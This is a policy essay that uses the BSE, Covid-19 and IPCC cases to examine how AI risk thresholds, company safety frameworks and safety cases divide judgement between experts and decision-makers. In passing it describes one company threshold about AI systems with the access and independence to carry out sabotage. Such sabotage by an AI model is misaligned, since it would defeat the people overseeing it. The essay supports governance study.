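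The policy collapsed in March 1996, when SEAC concluded that food contaminated with BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in young people. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), over 80 people had died of it or were thought to be dying when the inquiry finished its report. The government expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001.

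According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The inquiry also found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone can't reconcile that finding with the evidence, and MacGregor's reasons in 1988, which concerned public spending and trade, support their view.

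### Which account failed

Gummer's false certainty follows from the technocratic account. A minister who says that science alone decides can't defend his policy on any other grounds, so he has to keep the science looking certain. Gummer could instead have said that a small risk remained and that removing it would cost too much. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think this would have made it easier to add precautions later, because new measures would not have contradicted his earlier statements.

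MacGregor's refusal was decisionist in form, since officials advised and the minister weighed the costs and declined. The decisionist account is meant to make clear who is to blame, but the public could not blame MacGregor because it had never heard of his decision.

Southwood's silence is harder to classify. An adviser who omits an option because ministers would reject it has made the decision for them, which breaks the decisionist rule. His committee had also been in close contact with the ministry, which might count as the exchange the pragmatic account recommends. But the public had no part in it, and Southwood seems to have learned from the contact what not to ask for.

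Britain and Germany responded to BSE with different institutions. Britain moved food safety from the ministry that promoted farming to a new Food Standards Agency, which both assesses and manages risks. Germany, where two ministers resigned after BSE appeared there in 2000, separated risk assessment from risk management, which the Red Book committee had declined to recommend. Beck and colleagues prefer the German arrangement but doubt whether it can prevent manipulation where powerful producers have a lot at stake. SEAC also changed its practice. When it later advised on beef sold on the bone, it set out the consequences of several options and indicated which decisions ministers would have to make.

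### How officials explained trade disputes

The BSE inquiry took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and could quote private minutes. Researchers usually have no such record and have to infer people's assumptions from what they say. *Science in Trade Disputes Related to Potential Risks*, published by the Joint Research Centre in 2004, did this through interviews. Millstone, van Zwanenberg and three colleagues compared disputed risk assessments of growth hormones in beef, rBST (a hormone that makes cows produce more milk) and maize genetically engineered to produce its own insecticide. After reading the official documents, they interviewed officials, scientific advisers, companies and campaigners in Austria, France, Britain and the United States, as well as officials at the European Commission and the World Trade Organization.

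Their interviewees revealed their assumptions most clearly when they explained why countries disagreed. People who reasoned technocratically blamed bad science or political interference, nearly always in another country. An American biotechnology lobbyist told the researchers that studying the United States was pointless because "science rules regulation" there. Several officials called Austria's case against the maize unscientific, but none could name any of its arguments. A British adviser said that Britain and America had taken a purely scientific view of beef hormones, but replied "you must be joking" when asked whether American policy was really free of politics and economics.

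People who reasoned in decisionist terms allowed for honest disagreement. A Commission official said that societies facing the same scientific uncertainty could reach different decisions because their values differed. One interviewee repeated the old slogan that science should be "on tap not on top". The researchers found this view was widespread in every jurisdiction they studied and called it the prevailing orthodoxy.

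This view doesn't fully explain the dispute over rBST, where the experts had answered different questions. American regulators accepted that rBST increased mastitis, a painful infection of the udder, but they assessed only the risk to people who drank the milk and reclassified mastitis as a problem of "herd management". The European Commission asked one committee about public health and another about the welfare of the cows. The first committee's findings were inconclusive, but the second found that rBST caused substantially poorer welfare, and Europe banned its use indefinitely on that basis. More experiments on cows would not have settled the dispute, because both sides already accepted that rBST increased mastitis. They disagreed about whether that should affect the decision.

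Sometimes nobody wanted to make such a choice. British advisers on genetically modified crops could not agree on what counted as environmental harm. They disagreed, for example, about whether a species' disappearance from one place mattered if it survived elsewhere. Officials tended to think scientists should decide, while several of the scientists wanted guidance from ministers. An AI safety framework that left "severe harm" undefined would put evaluators in a similar position.

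The study has limits. The researchers chose interviewees by their jobs, could not establish how representative they were, and did not report how many held each view. They devised the categories themselves, along with a third, "transparent" model that follows the Codex rule on risk assessment policy, which Millstone has long defended. People may also talk like technocrats because it helps them in a dispute. The researchers noticed that officials tended to appeal to "sound science" when defending the less cautious policy. Even so, asking how someone explains disagreement among experts is a practical test for written proposals as well as interviews.

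### "Following the science"

British ministers returned to technocratic language in 2020. The BBC recalled how often decision-makers had said they were "following the science" during the Covid-19 pandemic, and pointed to a flaw in this. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that the scientists had been wrong to think they could control the first wave precisely with measures short of a lockdown, so a government that followed their advice in early March 2020 was acting on a mistaken belief.

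The UK's system of scientific advice during Covid-19 was decisionist. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times in two years and confined its advice to scientific matters, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report of the public inquiry that Hallett chaired. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) likewise describes scientific advice as only part of what ministers consider. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, acted as though he were free to choose, and in September 2020 he called a meeting with scientists who disagreed with the official advice.

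A decisionist system needs politicians to state their goals, and they often did not. Hallett found that advisers lacked clear objectives and did not know which measures the government had ruled out. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told her that the modellers had been slow to work out the effects of a lockdown in early March because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. His reasoning was close to Southwood's. The inquiry concluded that the response of Britain's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It also found that the failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives, according to Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The modellers' caution was only one of many causes of the delay, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

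Southwood had been close to the ministry, but most members of SAGE were cut off from ministers. Their advice reached ministers through Vallance and the chief medical officer for England, Sir Chris Whitty, who took care not to tell SAGE what ministers had discussed. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also made knowing which decisions their advice had affected "almost entirely a matter of guesswork", as one group's co-chair put it. Since self-censorship occurred under both arrangements, distance from politicians is unlikely to prevent it. It would probably help more if ministers stated their objectives and advisers had to list options they expected ministers to dislike.

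Ministers also have to understand the advice. Vallance wrote in June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Halving a risk spares one person in 1,000 if the risk was 2 in 1,000, but one in ten if it was 2 in 10. A minister who confuses relative and absolute risk cannot weigh a risk against the downsides of reducing it, even if his advisers leave that judgement to him.

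SAGE gave ministers a single consensus view. Mark Woolhouse, one of the modellers, objected that this left out minority opinions and steered ministers towards particular policies. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam, but she wanted the minutes to show how confident the scientists were and advisers to offer a range of options. These changes would meet part of Woolhouse's objection without asking a minister to settle a scientific dispute.

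The clearest case of blame passing to advisers came in the autumn of 2020. Modellers had drafted "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The government cited these publicly to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out less badly, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for making false predictions. But because the scenarios assumed no countermeasures, what happened after the government acted could not refute them. Ministers could have made the lockdown plainly their own decision by saying that they were unwilling to run the risk.

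### Governments in the room

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lets politicians and scientists talk to each other much more than SAGE did. Governments agree on the outline of each report, so they help to set the questions. Scientists write the chapters and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. They must reach consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence, but the authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

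In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on reducing emissions. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed rapid growth in the emissions of upper-middle-income countries. Several governments objected. Negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and the groupings might have suggested who should cut emissions next. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, though the material stayed in the longer report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject, and he suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers.

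The report's authors disagreed about the figures. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended sorting countries into groups and regretted the loss of useful analysis. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that such choices are never politically neutral. For example, a chart of recent emissions growth draws attention to countries such as China, and one of total emissions since 1850 to Europe and the United States. So the objecting governments had noticed a real value choice, but they could have asked for the second chart as well. Removing the first left readers of the summary with less information.

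Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group that wrote the 2014 report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch defended a version of the pragmatic account in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people can assess goals rationally by looking at what it would take to reach them. For example, a country might support a strict temperature limit until it learns that the plan for meeting it would turn farmland over to fuel crops and raise food prices. It could then change the plan or the limit. They conclude that scientists should map several policy pathways, with the costs, side effects and value assumptions of each, and let the public and politicians choose among them or ask for new ones.

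The 2014 summary did some of this. It reported that keeping greenhouse gases to a level likely to limit warming to 2°C would cost a median of 138% more without carbon capture and storage, but only 7% more if countries phased out nuclear power. An opponent of either technology could see roughly what giving it up would cost. Governments also gave the panel goals to study. In 2015, those meeting in Paris asked it to examine a limit of 1.5°C. It reported in 2018, and Britain and several other countries then adopted targets of net zero emissions by 2050.

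The experts who set out the policy options still decide which ones to include. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) that many pathways relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air by growing fuel crops and burying the emissions. Hardly anyone had done this on a large scale, and including it so often helped to make it look like a realistic policy. A broader group might have questioned it sooner, but delegates and scientists did most of the talking and the public had little part. The IPCC process is also slow. Its main reports are several years apart, while the ministers who faced BSE and Covid-19 had to decide within months or days.

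The Berlin meeting shows that when governments take part in the process, they can also edit the text. But the panel published the chapters, so Stavins and others could compare them with the summary and protest within weeks. By contrast, the public didn't learn how officials had edited SEAC's draft until an inquiry ten years later.

### Five failure modes

Each of these failures could recur when companies or governments rely on experts to judge AI models.

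| Failure | Case | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty | Gummer called beef "perfectly safe" after SEAC had declined to rule out a risk | A minister gave science as his only reason |
| Self-censorship | Southwood's committee did not propose a ban on cattle brains, and British modellers were slow to study lockdowns | Advisers guessed what ministers would accept |
| Hidden value choices | American regulators treated mastitis in cows as "herd management" | Nobody had openly decided which harms counted |
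| Blame passed to advisers | Critics attacked modellers over scenarios that ministers had used to justify a lockdown | Ministers cited the advice instead of defending their own judgement |
| Political editing | Officials cut warnings from SEAC's draft, and governments cut figures from the 2014 climate summary | People with a stake in the advice controlled its wording |

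## Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

American regulators could leave mastitis out of their assessment of rBST because nobody had openly decided beforehand which harms counted. Researchers who want AI companies to adopt thresholds hope to prevent such choices from being made late and in private. A company that has published a list of dangerous abilities will find it harder to justify an exception for a model it has just spent a lot of money on.

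*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares three things a threshold can measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models for closer study. The European Union's AI Act does this with models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. Capabilities are a better guide, and evaluators can test for them. People care about risk itself, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when they make decisions.

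### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

The derivation begins with a limit on risk. For example, a government might decide to tolerate a chance of at most 1 in a million per year that an AI model leads to a biological attack killing 1,000 people. Choosing that number is a value judgement, and so is deciding which harms the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but miss weapons that take years to develop. A limit on direct harms would leave out job losses caused by AI.

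A limit's strictness also depends on how finely it divides up the risks. American regulators used to cap the risk from a rocket launch at 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these caps with a single one of 100 in a million. A company that applied a limit to each of ten kinds of attack could accept about ten times as much total risk as one that applied the same limit to all ten together.

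Analysts then model the paths from an ability to the harm. In a deliberately crude example with invented figures, one group a year seriously tries to make a biological weapon, and one in ten successful attacks kills 1,000 people. If an AI model raises the group's chance of success by *q*, it adds *q*/10 to the yearly risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Most of this work is factual, but analysts have to decide which paths to include and how to fill gaps in the evidence, and the argument from inductive risk applies to both decisions.

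*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 experts who met to discuss risk models. An analysis that covers only some of the paths to harm gives a lower bound on the risk, but anyone setting a safety limit needs an upper bound. The paper also criticises the common shortcut of treating the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps and an AI model can get a novice through each one time in ten. If the steps were independent, the chance of success would be 1 in 100. But whatever gets the novice through one step may well get her through the other, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 10.

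The next task is to find the capability at which the risk passes the limit. In the crude model, this happens when *q* reaches 1 in 100,000. Evaluators must describe a capability that would help the group that much and devise a test for it. Someone must also decide how close a model may come to this threshold before the company treats it as having crossed it, which again requires judging which error is worse.

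The last task is to add safeguards. If filters and account checks stop the group from getting the model's help 99 times in 100, the tolerable value of *q* rises to 1 in 1,000. Whoever chooses the safeguards has to weigh the remaining risk against the safeguards' drawbacks, including the harm to honest biologists whose questions the filters block.

No practical experiment could locate these thresholds. Even at 1 in 1,000, researchers would need several thousand volunteers to expect a handful of extra successes, and they could not reasonably ask the volunteers to make a real weapon. The Red Book committee faced the same problem with rat experiments. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly did not ask how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues think this can make thresholds too strict,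 since terrorists may have no access to the model or society may have built up defences.

### Who should choose the limit, and how

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds" because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, which gives the company poor incentives and a weak claim to decide. But they want companies to write down the level of risk they accept rather than wait for regulators, since a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk either way.

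They name three trade-offs that anyone who sets a limit has to settle, and they offer guidance on each without settling any of them.

The first question is how to weigh harm against benefit. Greater benefits justify a less strict limit, but someone has to measure harm and benefit in the same units. Maritime regulators decided how much benefit society should get in return for the risk of one death by looking at aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefits from airlines' revenues. The paper argues that this method probably wouldn't work for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more than the revenue it brings to the company that made it possible. Revenue also doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the people at risk.

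Many industries account for the cost of safeguards by setting two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the limits, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Cost therefore affects what the operator has to do, but not where the upper limit is set.

The third concerns uncertainty. It is the same choice between false alarms and missed dangers that set the cut-off in Rudner's problem. The paper favours a larger margin of safety where the harm is worse or harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators do something similar. They allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and divide that chance by 100 for every tenfold rise in deaths. If they cared only about the expected number of deaths, they would divide it by ten.

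Koessler and colleagues repeatedly say that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions, not "determine" them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the risk threshold might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite an unfavourable risk estimate, because the capability had large benefits or because it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

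The paper's main reason for this position is that risk estimates are unreliable, and it predicts that decisions will rely more on thresholds as the estimates improve. It does not argue that a decision-maker should stay free to overrule a good estimate, so the position only superficially resembles the decisionist principle that advisers advise and politicians decide.

They also note that a binding limit gives a company a motive to produce low risk estimates. One of their remedies is to have separate assessors judge how much an AI model helps with each stage of a biological attack: devising, acquiring, producing, formulating and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily manipulate the overall estimate. They point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many terrorists there are and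 what they want. Neither side can complete the risk model alone, so the two would need to keep exchanging information even if politicians made all the value judgements.

### One risk, four limits

Koessler and colleagues write that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Anyone who tries this for AI will find that those limits differ widely. The paper cites a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

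Suppose analysts estimate that a new AI model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million of an accident on this scale. The table compares this estimate with the British and Swiss limits from the survey, the Dutch nuclear formula, and a sample limit from *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Marie Buhl and colleagues.

| Limit | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Verdict on 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
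| British, for transporting dangerous substances | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable, by a factor of 100 |
| Buhl and colleagues' sample | 1 in 10 million | Anything higher | Acceptable, by a factor of 10 |
| Dutch, for nuclear plants | 1 in a billion | Anything higher | Unacceptable, by a factor of 10 |
| Swiss, for fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion | Unacceptable, by a factor of 10 |

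A company could therefore release the model under British rules for tanker lorries but not under Swiss rules for tunnels, on the same evidence. Some of the gap may come from scope, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for all the tunnels in a country. An AI model in use around the world resembles neither a tunnel nor a fleet of lorries, and whoever chooses the comparison largely decides whether the model can be released.

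Better estimates would not remove this choice, but poor ones make it harder to see. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true risk might be as low as 1 in 10 billion, which the Swiss would no longer call unacceptable, or as high as 1 in a million, which is the British limit. A company wanting to release the model could dispute the estimate without having to defend a limit.

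### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union separately declared that they intended to identify thresholds too.

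The companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had arrived at them. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as academics, civil society and the public took part in assessing risks. A company could meet these commitments by consulting a few officials and publishing a brief explanation. The wording also favours home governments, although Koessler and colleagues note that harm from a frontier model could occur anywhere. An American company might consult the US government about a risk that people in Lagos or Jakarta would share.

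The commitments leave the final choice with the company. The government gives "input", so it acts as the adviser while the company decides, which reverses the usual roles in the decisionist account.

### What the companies wrote

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. A model passes the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It passes the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider it passed if its models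 could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seemed likely to speed it up further.

Passing a threshold used to have firmer consequences for Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it now says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, and in some cases when it has strong evidence that all its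 relevant competitors have good safeguards.

The level of risk that Anthropic accepts therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who appoint some of the directors, to approve the risk report if comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

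The same two people propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised thresholds three times between April and July 2026. In July it decided that the automated research threshold would not be passed if the pace of AI progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such revisions are sensible when a definition works badly, and the company publishes every change. But the definition also determines when the strictest recommendations apply, so a technical correction can change how much risk the company takes. Anthropic provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports, but this is different from asking outsiders how much risk to allow.

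OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the Critical level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying these thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

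OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition supplies the severity for a risk threshold but not the likelihood. To qualify for one of the tracked categories, a risk must also be plausible, new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because a risk must be measurable, which harms get thresholds depends on the state of the science. OpenAI puts some of the risks that don't qualify, including help with nuclear weapons, on a second list for further research. Its staff draw up the categories and take feedback from academics, other experts, industry bodies and the American government "where appropriate". An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the analyses of how harm might occur and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are overseen by a committee of the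 board, can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To find them, it traced how a model could cause severe harm and asked what minimum ability the model would need to play a part. It did not start from a numerical limit on risk. In its 2018 AI principles, Google had promised to proceed with risky applications only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one, and it leaves Google to judge both the benefits and the risks.

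The American companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Either fixed date is better than a baseline of competitors' recent models. With that baseline, every company could add a little to the risk without any of them ever passing a threshold.

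None of the three companies' thresholds sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues observe that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but is too loose to enforce consistently. A company could replace the phrase with a number, but its risk models have never been checked against an actual catastrophe, so the number might only look more exact. Some of the workshop's participants therefore thought a threshold's legitimacy also depends on whether people see the process behind it as independent and open to challenge.

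### Have technologists displaced democratic choice?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, focus mainly on military uses of AI. They argue that governments have failed to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own limits instead, "subverting democratic processes". In their view, talk of an arms race with China and of human extinction has served to justify looser standards than those that apply to aircraft or nuclear plants.

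They hold up Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk, as the model of how to do better. By their account, Starr thought a technologist in a democratic society should only quantify the risks, and he regarded experts making the decisions as a sign of autocracy. This is almost exactly the decisionist account, so their criticism amounts to calling threshold advocates technocrats.

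Koessler and colleagues have a good answer, at least for their own paper. They say that regulators should define the limits and that society needs to discuss how much risk it will accept, which is close to what their critics want. They can also reply that technologists may propose a limit without taking away anyone's right to choose it. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks that people routinely accept in daily life.

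The critics also oversimplify the history when they write that American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. If Koessler and colleagues are right that most regulators appear to have copied one another's numbers, many of the limits that now look like settled public choices had rather little deliberation behind them. Legislators have not left AI entirely to the companies either. A California law of September 2025, passed after the critique appeared, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths. The law still leaves companies to set their own thresholds and write their own safeguards. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the statutory definition in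 separate documents.

The criticism is much stronger against the companies than against the researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own thresholds. Since the critique appeared, Anthropic has also made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors, which is the kind of reasoning the critics objected to. Temporary limits can also become permanent. GovAI reports that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could have asked for something else, but they started from a form of regulation that the regulated companies had helped to invent. Researchers who tell companies to begin now and let regulators take over later need to explain how regulators will avoid inheriting the companies' choices.

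### The five questions

| Question | Koessler and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | Ideally regulators, otherwise companies | The company | The company, with outside feedback "where appropriate" |
| Who establishes the facts? | Companies, with regulators checking | Company experts, with outside review of some reports | Company staff and outside experts |
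| Who sets acceptable risk? | Ideally regulators, otherwise companies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| May the decision-maker decline the advice? | Yes, while risk estimates are unreliable | Yes | Yes |
| Can political judgement reopen the question? | Not settled | Company leaders can revise thresholds, but no elected body has a role | Company leaders can revise thresholds, but no elected body has a role |

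Both companies' policies are decisionist in form, except that executives take the role the theory gives to politicians. OpenAI's is also partly technocratic, because its experts approve the analyses that determine which paths to harm count, and because nobody outside the company has said what "sufficiently" means. Anthropic's is harder to classify, because the company has adopted its current division of labour for the time being but describes a different one as best. In that one, third parties, perhaps national regulators, would ultimately decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate.

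Koessler and colleagues' proposal is also decisionist, at least for the choice of a limit. They mention public consultation as an option, but a regulator could consult the public once and never reopen the matter. Their answer to the fourth question is the most likely to change. If risk estimates became as good as those for aircraft, the main reason they give for letting a company or regulator depart from a threshold would disappear, and officials might then apply the limit as mechanically as they were supposed to apply the Delaney clause. Democratic control would still be possible if a legislature had chosen the limit and could suspend it, as Congress did for saccharin. Koessler and colleagues do not discuss who should have that power.

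## Safety cases and what outside reviewers found in them

A company that uses capability thresholds still has to explain why a model below them is safe enough to release, or why its safeguards are good enough for a model above them. Some researchers want developers to give that explanation in a safety case, a form of argument that nuclear and aviation engineers use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential version of the proposal. Three of its five authors, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, also wrote the paper on risk thresholds. The kind of risk limit they recommended there can serve as the standard that a safety case has to meet.

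### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues illustrate each part of a safety case with a sketch for an imaginary model.

- The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free account, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The case stays valid only until the model has improved by a stated margin, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting and tools. The developer must then write a new one.
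- The objectives state what has to be true for the system to be safe enough. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the claims. It includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much users might improve it after release.

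Everyone involved assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In Millstone's terms, this is interpretative policy, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before anybody has looked at the system. This assumption suits people who think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

In a safety case, a developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and therefore that the thresholds in its safety framework were set in the right place. Showing that it ran the best available tests, or even that it followed the framework, isn't enough. Buhl and colleagues think this would expose hidden assumptions and let companies replace some fixed promises with claims such as "the safeguards are sufficient", which are more flexible but require more judgement from whoever checks them.

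In the sketch, the developer makes an inability argument, namely that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into capability red lines drawn by experts and presents evidence that the model crosses none of them. The evidence Buhl and colleagues list includes the results of a consultation to draw the red lines, with the experts' names and the method used.

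A small change in how experts translate a limit on risk into a list of abilities can allow far more risk than the limit permits, even though the task looks factual. In the crude model of biological attacks used earlier, a limit of 1 in 10 million would put the red line at an ability that raises the group's chance of success by 1 in a million. Suppose the experts instead drew it at 1 in 1,000 because smaller improvements did not seem worth worrying about. An AI model just below the line could then carry a thousand times the permitted risk, while the limit stated in the objectives would still be 1 in 10 million. No practical experiment could detect the difference, so a reader's best protection is to see how the experts reached their answer.

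### From developer to decision-maker

Usually, the developer writes a safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews the case and decides.

The reviewer has to judge whether the argument is sound, and the decision-maker has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A regulator doing both jobs could confuse the two without noticing. If she rejects a case for "insufficient evidence", she may have found a flaw in the argument, or she may simply want less risk than the developer does. The Red Book's remedy is to keep the two tasks distinct and write down the reasons. That would help here, but less so inside an AI company, where the author, the reviewer and the decision-maker may all gain from the release.

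### From nuclear plants to the Nimrod

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Regulators of energy, chemicals and transport had traditionally enforced design rules, such as how thick the wall of a pressure vessel must be. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a firm could follow every rule without asking whether its plant was safe.

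Safety cases belong to a different approach, goal-setting regulation. The authorities state the result they want, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and argues that it has done so. This approach is close to the decisionist account, and it depends on someone with authority stating a goal.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise that confirmed their assumption. They missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft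 and left a large share of the hazards they did list unresolved. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work.

Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The Nimrod safety case had all the roles that Buhl and colleagues describe, namely an author, an independent reviewer and a customer who made the decision, but none of them was trying to show that the aircraft was dangerous.

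Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how often safety cases prevent accidents, partly because serious accidents are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases work, while critics argue that they create false confidence because few people can write or review them well.

### Too late to change the design

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of the safety case but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that these researchers mostly describe a case that a developer writes when a finished model is ready for release. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin to design the system and revise it until the system is retired.

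They compare this with aviation. Aircraft are safe because engineers made many design decisions that reduced the chance of an accident, and tests, such as bird-strike tests, are only one step in showing that an aircraft is safe. A developer who argues solely from tests of a finished model is saying that nobody has found a problem yet.

Timing also affects what advice can achieve. Before training begins, a decision-maker worried about biological weapons can ask the developer to change the training so that the model learns less about them. Once the model exists, the remaining choices are mostly to release it, restrict it or hold it back, and the developer has already paid for the training. Under the pragmatic account, the parties need to talk while several options are still open, so an early safety case is more useful than a late one.

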